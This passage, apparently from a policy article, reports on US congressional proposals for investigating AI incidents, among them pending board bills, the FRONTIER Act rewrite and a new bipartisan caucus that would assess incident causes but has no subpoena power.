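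Both board bills will also lapse unless they pass before the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, which should help Markey if he reintroduces his bill. But the ten House members who called self-reporting insufficient named several bills they wanted passed, none of which would create an investigation board. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting.

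House members from both parties have started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of incidents itself with help from its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. It could give Congress a quick first account, but as an informal group of legislators it will have no subpoena power of its own and will depend on what those contacts choose to tell it.
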